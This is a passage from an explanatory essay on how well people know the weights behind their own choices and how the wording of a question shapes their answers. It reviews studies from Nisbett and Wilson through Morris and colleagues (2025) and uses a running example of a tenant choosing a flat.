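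It is less certain that participants and observers who give the same answers arrive at them in the same way. An observer who hears about a clumsy job applicant may imagine meeting her and consult their own reaction rather than apply a theory. People also sometimes know more about their own judgments than observers do. Newell and Shanks's 2014 critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cites three studies from the 1980s in which participants explained their own judgments better than observers could.

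Nisbett and Wilson had allowed for some cases like this. They accepted that people privately know what they were paying attention to, what they intended, and how they have reacted in the past, and that this knowledge could make them more accurate than an observer. They denied only that people can observe the process that turns such things into a judgment. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can attribute any advantage over observers to private knowledge. Peter White, whom Johansson and colleagues quote, concluded in 1987 that the original claim was "at present untestable".

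Wilson later narrowed the claim in his 2002 book *Strangers to Ourselves*. He still held that people must guess the causes of responses that arise unconsciously. But he accepted that they have privileged access to the causes of responses that come from conscious thought, and that the 1977 argument was wrong about those responses.

Much of this dispute makes no difference to someone who wants a true answer. If a tenant remembers that she kept checking train times while she looked at flats, she has useful evidence about how much the commute mattered, whether or not philosophers would call that introspection. She needs knowledge of herself that a stranger lacks, and both sides agree that she has some.

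### Did the shoppers really get it wrong?

Newell and Shanks argue that many of the famous demonstrations judged people's answers unfairly. They set four conditions for a good test of awareness. The questions should not reward people for looking sensible, and they should be about information that bears directly on the behaviour. People should answer during the behaviour or straight after it, with the same cues in front of them as when they acted.

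Newell and Shanks say that the stockings experiment fails the second condition, as Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller first argued in 1978. Shoppers tend to examine a row of goods from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new pair if it seems no worse. Since the pairs are identical, she will choose the last one. She chose by judging quality, as she told the interviewer, and position affected her choice only by setting the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one seen on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

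Nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the stockings in this way, so the explanation is a plausible guess. But it distinguishes whether a shopper knows which pair seemed best from whether she knows why, which the original study did not. She may know that she chose the pair that seemed best without knowing why it seemed best, given that the pairs were identical. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study are wrong about what the shoppers could have introspected about.

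This defence works less well for the applicant and the lecturer. People might well name an academic record, an accent or a spilled cup of coffee as a reason, and the experimenters asked directly what effect each had. A better objection is the delay between judgment and question, because the women in the applicant study read a long file and made four ratings before they explained any of them. Delay hardly explains choice blindness, since the photograph was out of sight for only about two seconds before the participant had to give reasons.

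Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they review. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree with them about the idea of an intelligent unconscious mind, but warn against inferring that decisions have no unconscious influences, which criticism of particular experiments can't establish.

### From planted causes to ordinary choices

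The experiments show that people can be sincerely and confidently wrong about whether a feature influenced them. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers did not pick their situations at random. Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose theirs largely because they expected people to be wrong. They also say that most of the features they expected to matter had no effect, and that many they expected not to matter did. So they were no better at predicting the causes than their participants were at reporting them. This is further evidence that the causes were hard to spot, but it doesn't make the situations a representative sample.

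Their own theory predicts that people will do better in other situations, giving accurate reports when the real causes are noticeable and plausible and few irrelevant features seem plausible. Rent and commuting time easily meet the first two conditions. But a flat has a dozen other features that could plausibly matter, so the theory predicts that tenants will name the features that influenced their choice and several that did not.

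To measure how often people are wrong about why they make ordinary choices, researchers would need a broad sample of those choices and the true cause of each. They cannot secretly change the features of every flat a tenant visits, so they compare the weight people say they give each feature with the weight inferred from their choices. Morris and colleagues used this method in 2025, and their results gave a much more favourable picture of self-knowledge.

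## Comparing the weights people report with the weights their choices reveal

To compare a tenant's stated and revealed weights, a researcher can ask her to rate many invented flats, perhaps 100, whose rent, commute and size vary independently. The researcher then uses regression to find the weights that make a weighted sum of the features match the tenant's ratings as closely as possible. After rating the flats, the tenant states how much each feature mattered, often by dividing 100 points among the features.

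The fitted formula describes how the tenant's ratings vary with the features, which may have little to do with how she thought. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) stresses this limit of the method. A weighted sum could reproduce her ratings even if she never multiplied or added anything.

### What the correlation measures

Researchers usually compare the two sets of weights by correlating them. Suppose the tenant's weights come out like this:

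| | Rent | Commute | Size | Kitchen | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed weight | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Stated weight | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The correlation is 0.90, even though she reported half the revealed weight on rent and five times the revealed weight on the kitchen. An agent who relied on her answers would spend far too much of her money on kitchens. The correlation is high because both rows put the features in the same order, and it doesn't reflect how much more evenly the second row spreads the weight.

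A stricter check is to put the stated weights into the formula and see how well it reproduces her ratings. Fitted weights always do better on the ratings used to fit them, so a fair comparison uses flats that the statistician left out of the fitting.

### Early studies of self-insight

In 1971 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the first studies of this kind. They concluded that people overestimate the importance of minor features and underestimate the few that matter most, as the tenant did in the table. In a 1970 study, for example, students judged nations on four features. Nearly all (98%) said they had used all four, but the fitted formulas showed that only 26% had.

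Harries collected the results of later studies and found the same pattern. Stated weights accounted for between 34% and 76% of the variation in people's judgments, depending on the study, and fitted weights accounted for more. Fitted weights also predicted judgments of new cases better. In a 1986 study of doctors assessing patients with rheumatoid arthritis, stated weights predicted judgments less well than equal weights did for 49 of the 89 doctors.

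People may report their weights more accurately when there are fewer features. In 1975 Cook and Stewart had people judge applications for financial aid, described by three features, and applications to graduate school, described by seven. With three features, the weights people stated explained 75% of the variation in their judgments, and weights fitted to those judgments explained 79%. With seven, the figures were 58% and 73%. The two kinds of application also differed in other ways, so the number of features may not be the whole reason.

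Average correlations between stated and revealed weights ranged from 0.2 in one study to more than 0.7 in another. Harries called this moderate self-insight. Reilly and Doherty, who ran several of the studies, complained that nobody had set a cutoff between poor and good correlations.

### Doctors who looked at more than they used

Harries's own participants were British family doctors, who read descriptions of more than 100 invented patients and said how likely they would be to prescribe each one a drug that lowers blood fats. Each description gave 13 facts about the patient. On average, only about four facts had a detectable effect on a doctor's decisions, but the doctors rated others as important too. Their stated and revealed weights still correlated at about 0.65, and at about 0.7 in a similar task on preventing migraine.

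Some of that agreement comes from knowing whether a fact makes prescribing more or less likely, which is easier than knowing how much it matters. When Harries compared only the sizes of the weights, ignoring their direction, the average correlation for the first drug fell to about 0.5.

To find out where the doctors' answers came from, Harries showed 30 of them descriptions of similar patients on a computer that hid each fact until the doctor asked to see it. She analysed the 19 doctors whose decisions could be modelled and had not changed since the first task. Their earlier ratings of importance correlated 0.65 with how often they looked at each fact, but only 0.46 with its effect on their new decisions. Even on the original task, the ratings correlated only 0.55 with the facts' effects.

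The doctors may therefore have been reporting what they paid attention to. A tenant could make the same mistake if she checks the energy rating of every flat, rarely changes her mind because of it, and later says that it matters a lot to her. Harries also offers another explanation, that doctors look at the facts they believe ought to matter and then rate those facts as important. The thesis reports a correlation of 0.59 between what doctors looked at and what they used, so the published version of the research, *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), seems to go too far in describing the two as dissimilar.

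### Picking out one's own weights

People may know their weights but be unable to put them into numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, tested this by having students judge potential room-mates and later asking them to pick out their own revealed weights from among other people's. The students did so far more often than would be expected by chance. Students in a 1989 study of job offers had also recognized their own weights, although their stated and revealed weights correlated at only 0.2.

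A student needs to know only one unusual thing about her weights to pick out her own chart, so this result is weaker evidence of hidden self-knowledge than it seems. If she knows that she cares about smoking more than her friends do, she can look for the chart with a tall bar for smoking, without knowing anything about her other weights. The students were also better at finding their stated weights than their revealed ones in three of the four versions of the 1992 study. They may have remembered some of the numbers they had given, or believed that the stated weights were theirs.

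Harries repeated the test with 32 doctors, an average of ten months after they had made their decisions. Each doctor saw bar charts of 12 doctors' weights and picked three that might be their own, so random picks would include the right chart a quarter of the time.

| Doctors who found their own chart | Revealed weights | Stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs to lower blood fats | 17 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
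| Drugs to prevent migraine | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

The doctors beat chance, but they did no better with charts of their revealed weights than with charts of their stated weights. If they had known their real weights but been bad at expressing them, they should have recognised the revealed weights more easily, so Harries rejected that explanation. But the doctors might have recognised some of their revealed weights because these resembled the stated ones, and after ten months they may not have remembered either set well.

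Doctors' stated weights were also generally more alike than their revealed weights. Their answers may have drawn on shared ideas about good prescribing, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people use shared theories to explain themselves. An interviewer who asked about priorities would underestimate how much the doctors differ in practice.

### Two ways to get the weights wrong

All these studies treat the fitted weights as correct and count any mismatch as the person's mistake. Rakow (2014) argues in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that this is unfair, because both the statistician and the person are trying to reconstruct how the judgments were made, and either can fail.

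Weights estimated from people's choices don't describe how they chose if they didn't use a weighted sum. Suppose a tenant rejects every flat over £1,200 and takes the largest of the rest. A regression will still produce weights for rent and size, because both affect her choices, but no set of weights describes her rule. Asking her to divide 100 points between rent and size doesn't let her describe it either, however well she knows how she chose.

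Even when the person does use a weighted sum, regression can miss the smaller weights. Rakow shows this with a formula that used seven features to calculate an applicant's chance of a university place. When he analysed the formula's outputs with the regression that researchers apply to people's judgements, only five features appeared to have a reliable effect. By the usual standard, a person who used all seven features and said so would seem to have overestimated the number. Some of the students who said they had used all four features of a nation may therefore have been right.

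Harries tested whether errors of this kind explained her doctors' results. A doctor might consider a patient's attitude to treatment only if the patient needed treatment, and so rate attitude as important even though it had little effect on average. She concluded that conditional rules like this did not account for the overrating. Rakow's objection therefore gives reason to doubt the size of the errors in the older studies, but doesn't show that there were none.

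### Letting people use short cuts

Morris and colleagues designed their 2025 experiments to avoid both failures. Five of their studies had 1,144 participants in total, in samples matched to the American population by age, race and gender. In two studies, people made their 100 choices between rental homes, each described on nine features. In a third, they chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The other two studies tested observers.

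Choices carry less information than ratings, because the tenant says only which home she prefers. To recover weights from them, the researchers assumed that the chance of choosing home A depends on how much higher its value is than home B's:

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

V is the value of a home under a given set of weights, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better home. If the two homes have the same value, the chance of picking A is 50%. If A is better, the chance rises towards 100% as the gap in value grows, and it rises faster when β is high. A computer then looks for the weights and β that best fit the person's 100 choices.

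The researchers fitted six versions of this formula. One used a full weighted sum, and the others used one or more shortcuts: deciding on a single feature, giving equal weight to every feature that counts at all, or noting which home is better on each feature but ignoring by how much. To check the method, they tested it on invented decision makers with known weights and shortcuts. It recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of the decision makers.

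Participants then reported their weights in three forms, to suit whichever method they had used to choose. They rated on a 100-point scale how much they had cared about each feature, ticked the features they had cared about, and named the one they had used most. They also said whether each shortcut described how they had chosen.

The stated and revealed weights matched well:

| Average correlation per person | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
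|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's three most important features only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

About half the people choosing homes used only one feature, so they could get a perfect score just by naming it. The second row shows that the result does not depend on these people. The third row addresses the possibility that people know which features they ignored but not how they weighed the rest.

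The problem with flat weights in the tenant's table matters less for these correlations, because the researchers also measured the average gap between each stated and revealed weight. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films.

However, the way Morris and colleagues combined the three kinds of report favoured the participants. If a person's choices suggested that she had used a single feature, they judged her mainly on the single feature she named. If her choices suggested a full weighted sum, they relied mainly on her 100-point ratings. Somebody who has only a tenant's answers can't do this, because they would need the tenant's choices to decide which answer to use. The researchers say that other ways of analysing the weights gave similar results.

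They also excluded about a fifth of the choosers. Most of the reasons were ordinary, such as not paying attention or failing comprehension questions about the instructions. But they also excluded people who gave incoherent answers about which levels of a feature they preferred, and some of those people may have had poor self-knowledge.

### Paid observers and surprised experts

A tenant might work out her own weights by remembering what she chose, as anyone watching her could. To test this, Morris and colleagues matched each of 421 observers with someone from the first home study or the film study. The observers watched all 100 of that person's choices, clicked the same buttons, and then answered the same questions about how the person had chosen. Unlike the choosers, the observers were paid more if their answers were accurate.

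The choosers' stated weights still matched the revealed weights better than the observers' guesses did. For homes, the correlation was 0.80 for choosers and about 0.63 for observers. For films, it was 0.57 for choosers and about 0.32 for observers. This is a harder test than Nisbett and Wilson's, whose observers had only a general description of the situation.

The choosers' advantage may come from private knowledge, such as a memory of having hated living in a small home, rather than from introspection. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this kind of knowledge. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of it and found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they watched. These findings count against the explanation but don't rule it out.

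A stranger who had watched someone make 100 choices between homes was about three quarters as accurate as the person who made them, at least by this measure. The experiment can't show whether asking people is better than fitting weights to their choices, because it uses the fitted weights to judge accuracy. Asking is more useful when nobody has 100 choices to analyse.

Before publishing, the researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The scientists expected much less self-knowledge than the experiment found. Their forecasts averaged 0.44, senior faculty members were the most pessimistic at 0.32, and only three of the 147 predicted 0.80 or higher. The correlations for Harries's doctors, 0.65 to 0.7, were already well above the average forecast, and above those for the people who chose films. The older reputation for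 poor self-insight came partly from how researchers described their results.

### Knowing the weights without knowing the method

People were less accurate about how they had combined the features. Only 35% and 36% of those choosing homes, and 47% of those choosing films, correctly reported whether they had used each of the three shortcuts. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, since the statistical method sometimes identified the wrong shortcuts. The experts' forecast of 36% was right on this point.

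People's mistakes about how they choose can matter as much as their mistakes about weights. Suppose a tenant says she weighed rent against commute, but she always took the cheaper flat. An agent who believes her will pay more rent for a shorter commute, and she will be unhappy with the choice.

People's accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance, though some of this variation is noise because there were only nine features per person. How well people understood the questions, which method they used and how well the formula fitted their choices together explained at most 27% of the variation in accuracy about weights. Neither attention, reasoning ability, experience nor how much insight people believed they had into themselves predicted who would be accurate. An interviewer therefore has no obvious way to pick out the people whose answers are reliable, and asking them how well they know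 themselves doesn't help.

### How far the good results reach

Participants saw the nine features in a table each time they chose, so they didn't have to notice that a living room was dark or decide whether darkness counted as a feature. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of a feature's influence when nobody has pointed it out. Choosing from a table may also be closer to memorising a file than to forming an impression, and in Beauvois and Cambon's experiment the participants who memorised were the ones who explained themselves accurately.

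The researchers also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later. They made participants wait seven seconds before each choice and asked for the reports straight after the last one. A tenant who visits six flats over a month and rents one has none of these advantages, and she can't notice a pattern in her choices because she makes only one.

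Making 100 similar choices may push people towards simple rules, which are easier to describe. The results for people who used several features somewhat reduce this worry. Morris and colleagues add that repetition might equally have made choosing more habitual and so harder to report. They consider their figures a lower bound, because any error in the fitted weights makes people look less accurate than they are. That holds for the task they studied, but people might do worse with real flats, where their weights might be different.

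The correlation was much lower for films than for homes, although the format and instructions were the same. Morris and colleagues described the films by features such as the quality of their plot, dialogue and cinematography. People may seldom think about films in these terms, though the studies did not test whether this caused the difference.

### Fourteen choices instead of a hundred

In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) developed a quicker test called the Knowledge of Weights paradigm. People made 14 choices, each between three options described by six features, and then divided 100% among the features according to how much each had influenced them. From the choices, the researchers estimated how much each person valued every level of every feature, such as each of five commuting times. A feature's revealed weight was the difference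 in value between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of those differences for all six features.

Fourteen choices are too few to estimate a person's weights from those choices alone, so the method starts from what the whole sample tends to want and adjusts this to fit each person's choices. This pulls the estimates for unusual people towards the average. No revealed weight in any of the studies went above about 70%, so the method would underestimate the weight on price for someone who cared only about price.

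In the first study, on buying a home, the weights people reported correlated at 0.54 with the weights their choices revealed. The second study randomly assigned 825 people to choose homes, jobs, colleges or romantic partners, and the average correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51. In a third study, on songs, the correlation was 0.39.

These correlations are much lower than those Morris and colleagues found, but they measure something different. Morris and colleagues compared each person's reported and revealed weights across the nine features. If everyone puts more weight on rent than on the kitchen and says so, everyone scores well, even though a stranger could have guessed that. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one feature at a time, to see whether those who *say* they care more than others about rent really do. Common knowledge about tenants doesn't help answer that question, which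 is closer to what an agent wants to learn by asking a particular tenant.

Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights. Even for them, the correlations between stated and revealed weights were only 0.59 to 0.65, because 14 choices give only rough estimates of the revealed weights. The real participants' correlations were not much lower, and the difference was statistically significant only for homes. A more sensitive measure showed clearer errors. The real participants' stated and revealed weights favored different options in 14% to 17% of choices, compared with 6% to 7% for the simulated people.

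### Which weights are the better guide?

The first group of home buyers repeated the task a day or two later. For a typical feature, people's stated weights on the two occasions correlated at 0.76, but their revealed weights correlated at only 0.47. Remembering their earlier answers may have helped people repeat them. But Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that the revealed weights would have correlated at 0.75 if everyone had applied their first-day preferences exactly when they repeated the task. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from people choosing inconsistently.

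That makes it harder to treat the revealed weights as the true ones. If a tenant says on both Monday and Tuesday that rent matters most, but her choices suggest rent on Monday and commute on Tuesday, her statements may describe what she wants better than her choices do.

Predictions of new choices point the same way:

| Choices predicted correctly | Same day | Other day |
|---|---|---|
| From revealed weights | 93% | 83–84% |
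| From stated weights | 82–83% | 81–82% |

Because revealed weights were estimated from people's choices, they naturally predicted those same choices very well. For choices made on a different day, they were only about two percentage points more accurate than the weights people reported. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The table makes stated weights look slightly better than they are. The predictions also relied on which levels of each feature the person preferred, and the researchers inferred those preferences from the person's choices. They do not report how well equal weights would have predicted the choices, and Dawes's results suggest that rough weights would also have done well.

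### Confidence, experience and enjoyment

People were confident in their stated weights in every domain, averaging 78 out of 100 for songs, where the correlation was lowest, and between 78 and 82 for homes, jobs, colleges and partners. Experience didn't obviously help people know their weights. In another study by Cash and Oppenheimer, parents of high-school-aged children knew their own weights for choosing a school no better than a general sample of adults did. This agrees with Morris and colleagues' finding about experience with homes and films.

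The study of songs also tested whether knowing one's weights leads to better choices. People chose among three songs based on descriptions of their tempo, length, decade and other features, then listened to all three. Only 40% had picked the song they enjoyed most, compared with the third expected from guessing. People whose stated and revealed weights agreed more closely were not significantly more likely to pick their favourite. Among people who did not pick their favourite, those with closer agreement lost slightly less enjoyment as a result (a correlation of 0.22), but the researchers had not planned to analyse that group separately.

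The low success rate is partly due to the features. A listener may know exactly how much she cares about a tune's tempo and length and still be unable to tell from them whether she will like it.

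## How the wording and format of the question change the answer

Stated and revealed weights both come from people's answers to questions, and experimenters can change those answers by changing only the question. Slovic argues that this happens because people have no "master list" of preferences for complex or unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a home, a job or a surgical treatment. Instead, they use shortcuts to construct their preferences on the spot. For example, they may start from a number in the question and adjust it, rely on the most important feature, or ignore whatever the options have in common. People tend to use different shortcuts for different questions, and so form different preferences.

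The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of possibilities in his 1991 article *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* At one extreme, people have a ready answer to any clear question about their values. At the other, they have settled views on only a few basic matters and must work out the rest when asked. In between, they have stable but incomplete views. A tenant who has commuted for ten years may be able to report how much she minds commuting, while someone about to start a first job has to guess.

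### Prices and choices that disagree

The best-known evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling. In 1973 Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported an experiment on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where they offered people pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 1 in 12 | 24 chips |
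| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 10 in 12 | 5 chips |

In one experiment, people chose between a safer bet and a long shot, each of which would win them nine chips on average. They chose the two about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% wanted more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

People weigh a bet's chances and amounts differently when they price it than when they choose between bets. When setting a price, they seem to start from the prize, which is already in money, and then adjust too little for the small chance of winning it. When choosing, they give the chances more weight. Slovic and colleagues call this scale compatibility, meaning that a feature gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. In one test they replaced cash with prizes such as a week's cinema pass, and the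 proportion of reversals, in which people chose one bet but priced the other higher, fell from 41% to 24%.

Preferences also reverse when no risk is involved. Given a choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% of people took the earlier payment. When asked what immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, 75% named a larger sum for the later one.

The same problem affects surveys that ask people to put a price on public goods. Julie Irwin and colleagues asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer. People tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% contradicted themselves in this way. Computers have familiar prices, and people can more easily give noble reasons for choosing clean air.

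### The most important feature counts for more in a choice

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988) found a similar disagreement in a problem about road safety. Programme X would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 people dead, while Programme Y would cost $12 million and leave 570 dead. When asked to choose between the programmes, 67% of people picked X, which saves more lives.

In a task called matching, other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally good. If someone said that X would be as good as Y at a cost of $40 million, then X must be worse than Y at its real price of $55 million, so this person should choose Y. By this reasoning, only 4% of the answers favoured X.

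The researchers call this the prominence effect, in which the more important feature gets more weight in choice than in matching. They suggest that people making a choice look for a reason, and "it saves more lives" is easy to defend. People filling in a number have to think about how much each life saved would cost, which here is about $614,000.

Tasks other than matching and choosing also produce conflicting answers. Fischer and Hawkins, in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993), found that people also favoured the option that was better on the most important feature when they judged how strongly they preferred one option to another. They did so less when they rated each option on a scale, and less still when they gave each option a monetary value.

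Researchers who infer weights from choices might get different weights if they asked for ratings instead. Lee and Hare (2021), in *Evidence Accumulates for Individual Attributes during Value-Based Decisions*, examined six datasets in which people evaluated snack foods one at a time and also chose between pairs of them. Models that kept the importance of each feature constant across the two tasks were worse at predicting people's choices, how long they took to choose, and how confident they felt than models that let it vary. A person who perfectly reported the weights she used to rate snacks could therefore seem to lack self-insight if researchers compared her report with her choices.

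### Features that count only in a comparison

Some features have little influence until people see two options side by side. In a 1996 paper on his evaluability hypothesis, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

| Average price offered | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
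|---|---|---|
| By people who saw only one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| By people who saw both | $19 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People who compared the two dictionaries could see that one was twice as complete as the other. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) gives the example of an audio system's "total harmonic distortion", a number that most buyers can judge only by comparing it with the numbers for other systems.

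This result is weaker evidence for constructed preferences than the road-safety problem, because the people who saw both dictionaries had learned something. They may have wanted a complete dictionary all along. An interviewer who asks about one flat at a time will still underestimate how much a tenant cares about features she can't judge without a comparison, such as energy use in kilowatt-hours. Asking her to compare flats can lead the interviewer to overestimate how much she cares about a feature, since people notice small differences between two flats that they would never notice while living in one.

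### Weights that ignore the range

The weight people give a feature should depend on the range over which it varies, so the answer should sometimes change with the question, but people often change it too little. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Fischer had people weigh the features of job offers. Starting salaries ran from $25,000 to $35,000, and annual vacation ran either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. When people rated importance directly, doubling the vacation range did not raise vacation's weight relative to salary, which halved the value they put on each vacation day.

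Researchers score sensitivity to an attribute's range on an index that is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust for it correctly. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the results. In Fischer's experiments, direct ratings of importance scored as low as 0.12, swing weighting scored 0.62, and questions about trade-offs scored between 0.63 and 0.78. Von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) produced an average of 0.34. They found smaller errors when they inferred the weights by regression than when they asked people for the ratio of one weight to another.

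Monat defends people who ignore the range of the options. He argues that they judge importance against the best and worst levels they know from experience, so they have no reason to change those judgments when the current options are similar. Analysts should therefore ask people for those levels and score the options against them, instead of asking for new weights each time. Monat tested this with 42 people who considered three cars priced between $22,900 and $23,100. One car cost $100 less than another but was slightly worse on fuel economy and style. Swing weights ranked the cheaper car higher for six people, and Monat's method did so for none.

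Monat counts those six rankings as errors, but a buyer could reasonably prefer to save $100. Monat also chose a case likely to be difficult for swing weighting, in which an important feature barely varied. Still, two thirds of participants preferred rating importance to swing weighting, and many called rating more intuitive. Questions that people find natural may therefore be better suited to fixed, familiar ranges than to whatever options are available that day.

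Asking people about whole outcomes means they don't have to adjust their weights, but it has a similar problem. Baron asked 53 people about buying a CD player or a television from stores at different distances from home. On average, they would pay about $16 to save an hour of travel when buying a $90 CD player, but about $29 when buying a $270 television. They seemed to value the same hour more when the price of the product was higher.

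The answer also depended on whether the question asked people to give up time or money. The same people would add only about half an hour to their journey to buy a $110 CD player for $90, which values an hour at about $40 instead of $16. They seem to have been reluctant to give up whichever one the question asked for. An agent trying to learn what an hour was worth to them could have got any of these three answers.

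### Splitting a feature into parts

Suppose an interviewer replaces "commute" on the tenant's list with "journey time", "number of changes" and "crowding". Together, the three should get the same weight that "commute" had. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) tested this in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, describing the same three objectives to people with three, four, five or six features. People put significantly more weight on the objectives described in more detail. This splitting bias appeared with several methods of asking, but it was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred weights from judgments of whole outcomes.

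Weber and colleagues suggest that details make an objective easier to notice and think about. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start by giving every feature on the list an equal weight and then adjust too little. Suppose the tenant's considered weights are 50% for rent, 30% for the commute and 20% for size, but she moves only halfway from equal weights towards them:

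| | Rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered weights | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Stated weights, with commute as one feature | 42% | 32% | 27% |
| Stated weights, with commute as three features | 35% | 45% | 20% |

The commute now ranks above rent, though the tenant has not changed her mind about either. So whoever writes the list can influence the result without saying anything false.

In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) objects that the early experiments showed the bias only in the averages of large groups, which may not describe any individual. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) report an experiment in which splitting a feature lowered its weight for some people and raised it for others. Splitting therefore distorts individual answers, but an analyst can't correct them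 all by subtracting a fixed amount.

Pöyhönen traces this and several other distortions to the way people use numbers. They know how they would rank the features, and then pick convenient numbers in that order, often in nearly even steps. The starting number then makes a large difference. One common method gives the least important feature 10 points and asks people to work upwards, while swing weighting gives the most important improvement 100 points. Pöyhönen gives an example of how one person might answer both, applied here to the tenant's features:

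| | Points, starting from 10 | Weight | Points, starting from 100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 70 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.29 |
| Commute | 40 | 0.29 | 90 | 0.26 |
| Size | 20 | 0.14 | 80 | 0.24 |
| Kitchen | 10 | 0.07 | 70 | 0.21 |

The two sets of answers put the features in the same order, but rent is seven times as important as the kitchen in one and less than one and a half times as important in the other. Using words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem. In one of Pöyhönen's experiments, people called one feature "strongly more important" than another in 22% of comparisons when the analyst took the phrase to mean five times as important, and in 18% when the analyst took it to mean 2.33 times.

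### Giving reasons for liking jam

Asking people why they like something can also change how much they like it. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.55 for the students who rated the jams without first writing down reasons.

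Wilson and Richard Nisbett had argued that people explain their feelings with plausible theories. If so, students who list reasons will think of whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and may then adjust their liking to match. A feature query could likewise lead a tenant to talk herself into caring about storage space because she could explain why it was useful.

However, people can disagree with experts about jam without being wrong about their own taste. A 1993 follow-up by Wilson, Schooler and others used a better test. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first explained their likes and dislikes were less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later. This supports the jam result, but it comes from the same research group and does not directly replicate the experiment.

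Other psychologists made the stronger claim that people choose better between complicated options when something distracts them from thinking. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no reliable benefit of distraction in a large replication and a review of earlier studies. Their result is a reason for caution about the jam study, which tested 49 students, but doesn't refute it, because the jam study compared giving reasons with not giving them. Giving reasons may do the most harm when people find their likes hard to put into words, as they do with jam more than with rent.

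### Discovered and inherent preferences

Economists were slow to accept that preferences depend on the question. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the experiments on gambles. They listed 13 possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed new experiments to remove them. To their surprise, people still reversed their preferences. Other researchers raised the stakes and got similar results.

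Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which is that people have underlying preferences, though their first answers may be impulsive and inconsistent, and discover them through practice, feedback and incentives to choose well. Two groups of researchers later eliminated the reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

The penalties make this evidence hard to interpret. If someone prefers the safer bet but puts a higher price on the long shot, a trader can sell her the long shot at that higher price, let her swap it for the safer bet, and then buy the safer bet from her at the lower price she put on it. After losing money this way a few times, she'll learn to give consistent answers. She may have discovered what she wanted all along, or only learned that inconsistency loses her money. Either way, few tenants get this kind of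 practice, because they rent only a handful of homes in their lives.

Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that studies of constructed preference exaggerate the influence of the question, because they examine what people choose and not what they turn out to like. People can have an inherent preference for something they have never tried, which becomes apparent when they experience it. For example, a tenant may discover after a month of living above a pub that she can't stand noise, regardless of how the letting agent described the flat.

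This is a good argument that people's preferences are not all invented during interviews. But it does little to support the use of feature queries, since the tenant could not have reported her dislike of noise before she moved in. On Simonson's view her earlier answer could be wrong, and on Slovic's she may have had no preference to report, so the interviewer can't rely on her answer in either case.

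### Building a preference carefully

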